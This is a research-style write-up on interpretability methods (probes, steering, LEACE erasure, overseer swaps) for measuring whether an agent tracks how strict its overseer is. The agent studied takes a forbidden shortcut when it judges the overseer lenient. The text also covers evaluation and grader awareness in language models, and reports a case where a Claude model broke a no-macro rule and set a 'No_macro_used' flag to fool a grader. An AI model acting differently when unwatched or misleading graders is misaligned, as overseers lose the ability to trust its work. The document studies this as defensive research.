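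Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changing a single direction had a larger effect than exchanging the whole state mainly when they had trained the direction to produce the largest possible effect. Distributed alignment search trains directions this way. In a published comparison of methods on 29 language tasks, its directions scored a median of two to three times as high as exchanging the whole state. The difference of means stayed close to the whole-state effect in most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests. They recommend reporting the ratio of the direction's effect to the whole-state effect, and not treating a learned direction as evidence about a location where exchanging the whole state does nothing.

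Swapping states between replays also makes a good sham test. If the agent keeps something like a count of objections, two replays with three objections each, in different orders, should produce the same estimate, so swapping their states should barely change its choice. Swapping Maria's state for Nadia's, when both objected at the same steps, tests whether the agent responds to the overseer's identity apart from her strictness.

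### Erasure

Erasure tests whether the agent needs the estimate to adapt its behavior to the overseer. The experimenter removes the linearly decodable information about the overseer's strictness and checks whether the agent still adapts.

The idea comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect a grammatical property from the activations of the language model BERT, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common label, and then tested how well BERT could still predict words. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%. A probe could also detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not make BERT's predictions worse.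 Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property affected BERT's predictions.

Removing hundreds of directions can destroy a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. It relies on a proof that such classifiers fail exactly when every group has the same average activation. With only two groups, strict and lenient, the formula reduces to

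$$h'=h-\frac{u\cdot(h-\bar h)}{u\cdot v}\,v,\qquad v=\bar h_{\text{strict}}-\bar h_{\text{lenient}},\quad u=\Sigma^{-1}v,$$

where $\bar h$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The vector $u$ works like a probe and determines how much to remove, and the difference of means determines the direction of removal. Averaging $h'$ over each group gives the same result for both, as the proof requires.

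*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT study with both methods. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted erasure for two of three properties, so its results were weak evidence of what BERT used. With LEACE, erasing a property lowered word-prediction accuracy by 4 to 23 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

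Erasure should leave the folder agent's encoded log-odds near their average, which is 0.12 after five remarks, or a probability of 0.53. The shortcut isn't worthwhile at that probability, so the agent should work carefully with everyone. Its average reward from the choice should fall from 0.50 to 0.30 if it was using the evidence ideally. A larger fall would suggest that the erasure damaged something else.

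Erasing the estimate once makes the agent start over from later remarks, but erasing it after every remark should keep the agent from building one up.

### Controls

Random vectors of equal size show how much any disturbance changes the behavior. This is a weak comparison, because a random vector in 128 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the agent uses. The twelve test overseers allow a harder one. Of the 108 ways to split them into two groups with the styles balanced, 44 put three strict and three lenient overseers in each group. For each of these splits, the difference between the group means reflects real differences between overseers but should contain little strictness. After scaling all the vectors to the same length, the experimenter can check whether the strictness vector changes the behavior more than any of the 44 others.

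Steering the agent along a direction for an irrelevant property, such as curt versus formal style, tests whether any meaningful change in the agent's view of its overseer makes it cautious. The style vector should affect the agent's use of the shortcut much less than the strictness vector does.

Task competence helps show whether steering has made the agent cautious or just confused. The steered agent should still put files in the right folders and finish the job. It also helps to steer in the opposite direction. When the experimenter lowers the encoded probability, an agent that was working carefully under Maria should start taking the shortcut, and a damaged agent is unlikely to do that competently.

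**Repeating the intervention on comparison policies** shows whether the effect depends on what the agent learned. One of these networks trained with overseers whose type never affected the best action, so pushing it along its own strictness direction should have little effect on whether it takes the shortcut. Another network receives the overseer's type as an input, and flipping that input shows how large the effect would be if the intervention succeeded completely.

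A real effect should also grow steadily as the activations move further along the chosen direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies both standards to a robot policy. It measures the share of situations in which the response consistently rises or falls with the size of the change, and the share in which the chosen direction has a larger effect than three random directions that move the activations equally far.

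### A puzzle solver that follows the pushed plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of probe directions changing a game-playing agent's behavior. The recurrent agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The researchers used linear probes to decode from the agent's activations whether it would later step onto each square, and from which direction. They used other probes to decode where it would push the boxes.

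The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so diverting the agent counted as a failure if it then couldn't solve the level.

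| Layer receiving the push | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent takes the long path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which were about as long as the probe vectors, often worked too, so the comparison is necessary. Weak and strong pushes succeeded less often than moderate ones. The researchers think the strong pushes failed because they created activations unlike any the agent normally produces.

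In another set of levels, the unaided agent always blocked a corridor it needed to enter later. Probe vectors for a better plan let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Damage is an unlikely explanation, since merely disturbing the agent's representation would rarely produce the right solution.

These results make steering a reasonable method for a recurrent folder agent, but the Sokoban probes decode the agent's future moves. An estimate of strictness affects the action less directly, because the agent must still combine it with the payoffs. Bush and colleagues also repeated the push against the short route at every step, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly new observations would have overridden a single push.

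### A corridor agent that ignores it

In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) tried a similar method on an agent's estimate of its partner's goal. Two agents in a small grid had to reach goals at the ends of three corridors without colliding. Each knew its own goal but had to infer the other's from its movements. A linear probe for the partner's corridor started with an F1 score of 0.344, about chance, and reached 0.903 by the fifth step.

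Adding the probe's direction to the activations slightly shifted the agent's action probabilities at that moment but did not redirect the agent. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. Cao attributes this to the probe finding a direction that predicts the partner's goal but that the policy doesn't use.

Other explanations are possible. The agent's own goal was fixed, so a false belief about its partner may have given it little reason to change its behavior. Cao also reports only one steering strength and steered with the probe's weights, which Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest may be a poor choice. The probe result is also uncertain because both agents ran on the same network weights. The decodable goal could reflect how that network encodes its own intentions rather than an inference from watching the partner. Using people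 or separate programs as overseers would avoid this problem.

### When a null result misleads

If steering the folder agent has no effect, the policy may not use the probe's direction. If exchanging the whole state changes the agent's choice but steering along the strictness direction does not, the past remarks affect behavior through something that direction misses. The experimenter can then try the difference of means or another layer, or calculate how sensitive the choice is to a small change along each direction.

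Duplicate copies of the estimate can also hide an effect. If the agent holds the estimate in two recurrent layers, erasing it from one may not change the agent's behavior. Makelov and colleagues note that backup components can also become active when an intervention disables the usual ones. Exchanging the states of all recurrent layers together leaves no copy behind. For language models, *LEACE* describes erasing a concept at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't restore it from an earlier one.

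**Information can survive linear erasure.** The LEACE formula removes only differences between averages, so information that needs a nonlinear readout can remain, and later layers may still use it. Strictness could also raise an activation for legal folders and lower it for photo folders. The overall averages for strict and lenient overseers could then be equal, but a linear probe would still succeed within either task. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each task. After erasing, the experimenter should fit new linear and nonlinear probes, both overall and within each kind of folder. If these probes can still predict strictness, unchanged behavior doesn't rule out that the agent uses it.

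### When a positive result misleads

An intervention may change the agent's behavior by producing unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often produce them, even when they only recombine natural values. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center. Unnatural activations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also trigger computations that the network never normally performs.

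Measuring how far the changed activations are from natural ones doesn't reliably identify the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted four language models with hidden pathways that only an intervention could activate. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did.

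Their alternative is to limit every later unit to the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the effect disappears. This identified false successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, in a search that had to avoid the main directions of variation.

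The folder experiment has an advantage here because encoded probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both occur naturally in it. The experimenter can keep the push within that range, apply the range limits from strict replays to the later layers, and check whether the agent still becomes cautious. Agreement with the exchange results would add support.

Makelov and colleagues describe a related problem, the **dormant pathway**. Restated for this setting, their toy network has three activations. The first rises with strictness, but nothing downstream uses it. The second never varies, but would make the agent more cautious if it rose. The third rises with strictness and controls caution. If caution is twice the second activation plus the third, going from a lenient to a strict episode changes the activations by $(1,0,1)$ and raises caution by 1.

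If we exchange only the part along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the formula changes the activations by $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which also raises caution by 1. The experimenter hoped for this behavior, but the third activation, which normally controls caution, has not changed. Caution rises because the strictness signal in the first activation has switched on the second. Comparing this effect with that of the whole-state exchange wouldn't reveal the problem, because both equal 1.

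Exchanging the two activations separately reveals the problem. Exchanging only the first has no effect because nothing uses it, and exchanging only the second has no effect because it is the same in both episodes. The difference of means avoids the problem in this example, since the dormant activation has the same average under strict and lenient overseers and so gets no weight. The danger is greatest for directions found by searching for an effect on behavior. Makelov and colleagues used such a search in GPT-2 and found a case of this. Exchanging one direction within a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although exchanging the entire component did not reduce it.

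## Replacing the overseer in the middle of an episode

Replacing the overseer during an episode can show whether the agent accumulates evidence about which overseer is present, because an old estimate should take time to change. Suppose Maria, who is strict, supervises the folder agent for ten steps, and then Leo, who is lenient, takes over.

### What each policy should do

A silent swap replaces the overseer without telling the agent. An agent with an overseer-invariant policy behaves as before, while one with a reactive policy changes its behavior immediately. In the running example, strict overseers stay quiet at 40% of routine steps and lenient ones at 80%. When Leo, who is lenient, replaces Maria, who is strict, the reactive agent therefore goes from taking the shortcut in 40% of final choices to taking it in 80%, starting with Leo's first remark. With an identifying policy, the share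 of final choices in which the agent takes the shortcut rises over many steps.

In an announced swap, the agent receives a message that a new overseer has taken over, but not which type. The identifying agent should discard the old evidence and return to even odds, at which it still works carefully. After about two steps with Leo, the probability of "strict" falls below 0.35 and the shortcut becomes the better choice. The message makes no difference to the other two policies.

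A false announcement is the same message sent without changing the overseer. If Maria stays, the agent's estimate should fall to even odds and climb again, but its behavior should not change, because it should already work carefully at even odds. If the overseer is still Leo, who is lenient, the agent should stop taking the shortcut for about two steps and then resume.

A sham swap replaces Maria with Nadia, who is just as strict. If the agent's estimate of strictness still changes, the handover itself caused the change, perhaps because Nadia uses different stock phrases. The handover then probably also causes part of the change measured in the real swaps.

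Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, similarly varied the information a network received about a change. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once. Some networks got no information about the timing, some got the interval in which the change would fall, and others got the exact point, either in advance or only afterward. Errors jumped at the change in every version, but the networks given the exact point recovered faster. Those given it in advance were also more accurate before the change, because the others' predictions had to allow for a change that might already have happened. An agent that expects swaps should likewise be less certain which overseer is present, even when no swap has happened.

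### How long the old evidence lasts

Each step under a strict overseer adds $0.6\times1.10-0.4\times0.69=0.38$ to the log-odds of "strict" on average, so ten steps bring them to about 3.8. After a switch to a lenient overseer, each step subtracts about 0.33 on average. The estimate reaches even odds after 12 of these steps and the shortcut threshold, at log-odds of −0.62, after 14.

These figures assume an observer that rules out any change of overseer. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the rule for an observer that expects the source of its evidence to switch to the other type with probability $H$ at every step. Before adding the new evidence, it shrinks the old log-odds $L$ to

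$$\psi(L)=\log\frac{(1-H)\,e^{L}+H}{H\,e^{L}+1-H}.$$

With $H=0$, the rule keeps all earlier evidence and is the running sum from the earlier example. With $H=0.5$, it discards earlier evidence at every step, which gives the reactive policy. For values of $H$ in between, the carried-over log-odds can never exceed $\log\frac{1-H}{H}$, however long Maria has been objecting. This limit is 2.94 when $H$ is 5%.

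The table gives the number of steps after a swap at step 10, using average evidence throughout.

| Expected chance of a change of type per step | Strict to lenient: even odds | Strict to lenient: shortcut pays | Lenient to strict: shortcut stops paying | Lenient to strict: even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 5% | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The remarks after the swap are equally informative in every row, so the lag depends on what the agent has learned to expect about swaps. A long lag doesn't mean the agent is bad at identifying its overseer.

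Moving the swap later provides a second check. If Maria stays for 20 steps instead of ten, an observer that never expects a change needs 23 steps to return to even odds, while one that expects a 5% chance of a change still needs about five. The 20-step episodes planned earlier are too short for either swap time, so the experimenter should train and test the agent on longer ones.

Individual episodes will differ widely from the averages. The log-odds are 0.2 if a strict overseer happens to object four times in ten steps, and 7.4 if the overseer objects eight times. The experimenter should therefore compare the agent with an ideal observer that has seen the same remarks.

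There is good evidence that networks learn such expectations from training. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict streams of zeros and ones. The probability of a one changed at hidden points, much as the rate of objections does when the overseer changes. The best networks of nearly every kind came close to the ideal predictor on the change-point distributions for which one was known. The networks also learned when to expect changes that came at fixed intervals.

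The researchers also tested the networks on change points from a different distribution. Networks trained on one of the original distributions performed much like the ideal predictor for that distribution, so they had kept its assumptions about when changes happen.

People learn switch rates too, though imperfectly. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, subjects judged which of two sources had produced each point on a screen, while the source switched at rates between 5% and 95% per trial. Nobody told them the rates, but the values of $H$ that best explained their choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* describes the same fitting method. It would also work on the folder agent, with one fit to its choices and another to its probe readings. Similar values of $H$ from both fits would suggest that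 the choices and probe readings reflect the same estimate.

### Measuring the two lags

The probe lag is the time the decoded estimate takes to turn, and the behavioral lag is the time the agent's choices take. An aggregate success rate would blur both. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) recommends paired runs for a related problem, how language-model agents recover from outdated information, with every run continuing from the same saved state. For the folder agent, the procedure would be:

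1. Run an episode to step 10 and save the agent's complete state.
2. Continue one copy with the same overseer and one in each of the four conditions.
3. After every later step, record the log-odds that the probe reads.
4. At the same points, make a temporary copy, offer it the final choice between the shortcut and careful work, and discard it.

The temporary copies matter because a choice in the main run would provoke a remark and so change the evidence. They also rule out habit as an explanation for a slow response, because an agent that faces the final choice only once can't repeat an earlier answer to it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model intended to stand in for human subjects, on a choice between two slot machines whose payoffs reversed partway through. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the same machine even after the reversal.

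The twelve test overseers allow twelve swaps from a strict overseer to a lenient one of the same style, twelve in the other direction, and twelve sham swaps. The experimenter should train the probe on episodes without swaps and apply it to single steps. Averaging the hidden state over the episode, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did for their probes, would itself create a lag.

If the agent acts on its estimate, its behavior should change when the encoded probability of "strict" crosses 0.35, so 0.5 is the wrong threshold for comparing their timing. After a strict-to-lenient swap, the probability falls below 0.5 about two steps before behavior changes, but after a lenient-to-strict swap, it rises above 0.5 about a step after behavior changes. An experimenter who used 0.5 could conclude from the second case that behavior changes before the estimate does and so can't depend on it.

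If the agent's behavior changes well before the reading crosses 0.35, it probably depends on something else, such as the latest remark. If it changes well afterward, the agent may be using another, slower representation. Even a perfect match in timing could be coincidental, so the experimenter should also set the encoded log-odds to zero as Leo takes over. This should cut the behavioral lag from about 14 steps to about two. If the lag stays at 14, the agent isn't relying on the estimate that the probe reads.

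### A new cooking partner at half-time

Mon-Williams and colleagues used their cooking agent to run the closest published experiment. In half of the training episodes, the partner changed at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through the 600 steps. In the test episodes, the change always came at step 300. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving soup, and the second was the reverse.

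In all three kitchens tested, soup production rose again after the partner changed. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving. The researchers also averaged the hidden state over each half of the episode and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The first-half averages fell roughly where averages from episodes with only the first kind of partner did, and the second-half averages moved to the region for the second kind.

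The agent adapted, and its hidden state changed when the partner did. The experiment can't show whether its behavior or its hidden state changed first, because each average covers 300 steps and the researchers didn't run a probe at each step across the swap. They also estimated production over a sliding window of about 50 steps, which would hide a short lag. The hidden state may have changed partly because the agent was giving different instructions. A sham swap, in which the new partner has the same abilities as the old one, would have shown how much the change of partner matters by itself.

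The timing of the change is another weakness. Step 300 is the middle of the training range, so an agent that had learned when to expect a change could have started adjusting based on the step count. Dudley and colleagues avoided this by training with changes between positions 10 and 20 and testing with a change at position 12.

### The robot hand's changed physics

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes a similar test from 2019, in which the hidden property was the physics of the simulation. OpenAI's researchers ran 10,000 trials in which a simulated hand flipped a cube, and they introduced a disturbance after the tenth successful flip and again after the thirtieth. They measured how long each flip took and how often flips failed. They averaged the times only over trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out of the later averages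 and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to improve.

Without any disturbance, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4, with most of the gain in the first few flips. The researchers then tried three disturbances:

- **Erasing the policy's memory** made the next flip much slower, though not as slow as the first one of the trial, since the hand already held the cube well. Failures stayed close to zero.
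- **Redrawing the physical parameters** while leaving the memory intact also slowed the hand, and it caused more failures than erasing the memory did. The researchers suggest that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics.
- **Disabling a random joint** made failures jump and then decline gradually. Performance never quite caught up with that of a hand whose joint had been disabled from the start.

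The contrast between the first two suggests that outdated information can be worse than none. The same holds for the folder agent when a strict overseer replaces a lenient one. An agent with no memory of Leo would work carefully and earn 0.3, while one that still expects him would take the shortcut and earn −1.

The researchers offer two explanations for the disabled-joint result. The policy may have "locked in" information from before the damage, or it may have had at least ten more flips to learn from when the damage came early. An overseer experiment could separate these explanations by giving the agent the same number of remarks from Leo after ten steps with Maria as from a fresh start.

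A small nonlinear network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted the cube's size from the policy's memory. A second version sorted the size into eight ranges instead of two. Random guessing among eight ranges leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. Using the policy's memory reduced this by about 0.9 bits within five seconds, roughly the time of the first flip. The uncertainty then leveled off at about 2 bits, which the researchers interpret as the policy storing only what it needs.

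Policies with more varied training held more information in memory. In a related task, turning a block, the simple predictor's accuracy for the block's size rose from 68% with the least varied training to 83% with the most, though the policies with more varied training also trained for longer. The researchers didn't report the predictor's output after the disturbances, so the study measured only the lag in behavior.

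### Trackers that allow for a change

Some recent agents estimate their partner's strategy with a separate algorithm, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of expecting that strategy to change. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces one such agent, TALENTS, for a harder version of Overcooked. TALENTS groups recorded play into typical strategies. At each step, it uses every strategy to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to those that predict well. It then plays its learned response to the strategy with the most weight.

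After each update, TALENTS moves a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight back to all $K$ strategies equally:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

No strategy's weight can then fall so low that it takes hundreds of steps to recover. With two strategies, this shrinkage is the same as in Glaze and colleagues' rule when $H=\alpha/2$.

In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the partner at step 1,200, halfway through the episode. A version of their agent without the sharing step did not update its belief to the new partner and earned less in the second half. They call its bias toward the original partner irrecoverable, but the agent may only have been updating very slowly. If both partners reveal their strategies at the same rate, 1,200 steps of evidence for the first partner take another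 1,200 steps to cancel, which is the rest of the episode.

### Swaps that never happened in training

Under the original training plan, each overseer stays for a whole episode, so the folder agent has no reason to expect a change. The ideal lag is then 14 steps. The agent may take longer, because its hidden state after a swap could be unlike any it had in training, so it could fail to adapt even if it does keep an estimate of which overseer is present.

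The remedy is to train a second agent with swaps and compare it with the first. At each step, the training program should replace the overseer with probability 10%, drawing the replacement from a pool split evenly between the two types. Half the replacements will have the same type as before, so the type will change with probability 5% per step. If the behavioral lag is about 14 steps for the first agent and about seven for the second, the agents have probably learned from training how likely a change is.

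Training swaps shouldn't always reverse the type. In one of Dudley and colleagues' tasks, the new rule was roughly the opposite of the old one, and a network that had information about when the change would come learned to use the old examples rather than discard them. Similarly, a folder agent trained only on reversals could flip its log-odds from 3.8 to −3.8 as soon as it detected a handover, without waiting for a remark from Leo.

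### A change of voice

If chatty Tom replaces Maria without an announcement, his first "Looks great, carry on!" still reveals that the overseer has changed. The agent can then reset its estimate to even odds, as it would after an announcement, and take the shortcut about two steps later. An experimenter who expected a lag of 14 steps might mistake this for a reactive policy.

Choosing a replacement with the same style helps, but even Maria and Leo use different stock phrases. If the agent notices the new voice in a sham swap from Maria to Nadia, the probe reading should dip toward even odds and then recover. If the dip is large, the experimenter can run a stricter silent swap that keeps Maria's name and phrases and only lowers her probability of objecting from 0.6 to 0.2.

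### Old feedback that stays in the context

A language model can reread Maria's objections after she has left, so it may rebuild its old estimate even if the experimenter resets that estimate at the swap.

The lag calculation also assumes that every remark counts equally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found instead that each additional example has less effect on a language model. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fit a certain persona, and its log-odds of answering in the same way grew more slowly than the number of examples. The examples all fit the same persona, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would weigh later evidence against conflicting earlier evidence. The lag after a swap will be longer than calculated if late remarks count for less because many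 others precede them, and shorter if the model favors recent text.

Language models can adapt quickly when they can see the whole history. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs that changed strategy mid-game. The best model recovered in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part and the paper's introduction contradicts its results by describing the models as slower than people. By the same measure, the model took 2.1 rounds against opponents that never changed, so the change may have added fewer than two rounds.

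*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports the opposite result. Transformers trained to improve at a task from the record of their earlier attempts didn't adapt to their teammates, even when the record included the teammates' actions. A model may therefore fail to use evidence that is in its context.

To test how much the old feedback matters, the experimenter can repeat the silent swap in a matched run and delete Maria's messages at the moment of the swap. If the lag drops to about two steps, those messages were delaying the update to the agent's estimate. Deleting messages is itself unusual, so the experimenter also needs a control run that deletes equally long messages on an unrelated topic.

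### When caution hides the new overseer

The lags in the table differ by direction for two reasons. A step with a strict overseer provides slightly more evidence than one with a lenient overseer. The threshold for taking shortcuts is also above a 50% estimated probability that the overseer is lenient, so the estimate has to change less for the agent to become cautious again than for it to start taking shortcuts. In live episodes, the agent's own behavior can make the difference in lags much larger.

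Under Maria, the agent may start to ask before it moves anything. Suppose strict overseers then object to only 10% of its steps and lenient ones to 5%. When Leo takes over, each step lowers the log-odds of "strict" by 0.017 on average, so the agent needs about 266 steps to resume the shortcut instead of 14. An agent that expects a 5% chance of change never resumes it if every step provides this average evidence. Its old evidence fades, but the new evidence is so weak that the probability of "strict" settles at 0.46, which is still high enough for the agent to keep working carefully.

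When a strict overseer replaces a lenient one, the agent's own behavior reveals the swap. An agent that has been emptying folders under Leo continues under Maria, and she objects. If strict overseers object to 90% of shortcuts and lenient ones to 10%, each objection adds 2.2 to the log-odds that the overseer is strict, so two are enough to restore the agent's caution.

Some agents learn to avoid this trap by testing their partners. *NestRL* (2026) describes an agent that waited until its partner revealed which recipe it was following. A second agent, trained with partners that waited, learned to take the initiative. When it didn't know its partner's capabilities, it picked up a single ingredient and held it to test the partner. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to the partner's recipe in 61% of episodes.

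*ConventionPlay* (2026) reports that agents trained with another method deadlocked, each making non-committal moves while waiting for the other to commit. The paper's own agent tests whether its partner will follow it to a better arrangement, and loses little if the partner turns out to be inflexible.

The folder agent could run such a test by moving an unimportant file without asking. Its lag after a strict-to-lenient swap would then depend on how often it tests, so the experimenter should log every unprompted test and the overseer's response. The replays allow a fairer comparison between the two swap directions, because they fix the agent's actions and let the experimenter keep the objection rates at 0.6 and 0.2. A long lag in live episodes but not in the replays would mean that the agent can revise its estimate, but that its caution in live episodes keeps it from getting the evidence to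 do so.

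## Finding grader awareness in language models

The tests so far have mostly assumed a recurrent folder agent, but a language model could do the same job. Researchers have searched language models' activations for grader awareness, which is an internal representation of a grader's existence or of what the grader rewards. Grader awareness is related to an estimate of which overseer is present, but a model can have one without the other.

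### What changes in a language model

A language model can work out Maria's strictness again at each decision because the whole conversation stays in its input. It may therefore hold no estimate between decisions for a probe to detect.

A probe's results depend on the token (the word or piece of a word being processed) as well as the layer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a prompt as a test. They checked whether probes could predict the sign. On prompts from real users, the probe with the best overall results had an AUROC of 0.79 just before the model began its reasoning, but only 0.64 at the start of the reasoning.

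A language model has also encountered the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text covers exams, benchmarks and AI training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. A linear probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base model, which had only been pretrained. The separation improved after fine-tuning on example answers and then stayed about the same.

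An untrained network, one of the baselines for the recurrent folder agent, would therefore be too easy to beat. A better comparison is the same language model just before randomized-overseer training.

### Contrast-pair vectors

An experimenter can label folder episodes as strict or lenient, but can't label them by whether the model has a grader in mind. Contrast pairs avoid the need for such labels. The experimenter writes two prompts that differ only in the concept of interest and subtracts the activations at their final tokens:

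$$v=h(\text{prompt that mentions grading})-h(\text{matched prompt that doesn't}).$$

To measure the concept at token $t$ of a real episode, the experimenter subtracts the average activation $\bar h$ from the token's activation $h_t$ and calculates the cosine between the difference and $v$. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started with the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared it with longer versions. These added that the code was part of a training episode, that a grader would score its correctness or style, or that the Assistant was exploiting a language-model judge.

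The vector contains everything that differs between the two prompts, including their wording, so it may respond to any text about grades. For the folder agent, a strictness vector could be built from the prompts "The reviewer objects to most steps:" and "The reviewer objects to few steps:". It could be treated as a measure of strictness only if it distinguished the strict test overseers from the lenient ones.

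### Turning activations into text

With contrast pairs, the experimenter has to choose a concept in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a written description of whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error,

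$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2.$$

A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to recover. The researchers first fine-tuned both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

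Training rewards NLAs for accurate reconstruction, not for true statements, so they can confabulate. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often correct when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighboring tokens rather than appearing in isolation. But false claims remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. The researchers could check only claims about the input text, and there is no equivalent way to check a description of what the model believes.

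They did find causal support in a toy case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but NLA descriptions showed that it had registered which numbers earned reward.

The researchers then edited the descriptions, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations at a single token of the prompt made odd answers much more common, and the model still always answered with a number. Adding a random vector worked less well. But the behavior was sensitive to the exact prompt, and the prompt stated the reward, so the model didn't have to infer it as the folder agent would.

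To measure awareness across a whole transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being evaluated. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50 transcripts), and both transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

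The rate is hard to interpret because a single positive description is enough to count a transcript. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. But if the relevant passage fills 1% of a long response, all 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently for this reason. Even tokens next to those open statements produced descriptions with no sign of awareness. The measure is therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model is aware.

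### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic applied these methods to a version of Claude Mythos 5. It published the results in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests. The researchers studied coding environments from the model's training and grouped them by the risk of grader hacking, in which the model exploits a model-based grader to get a higher reward.

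For each episode, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's own text, generated NLA descriptions for them, and had a judge check the descriptions for grader awareness. A Claude model then reviewed the flagged descriptions alongside the transcript and a summary of the environment. It decided whether the episode showed awareness that the model had not put into words, and classified such awareness as nominal if the model only represented that a grader existed, or exploitative if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

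In an example of the exploitative kind, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added a variable "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's text contained no such reasoning.

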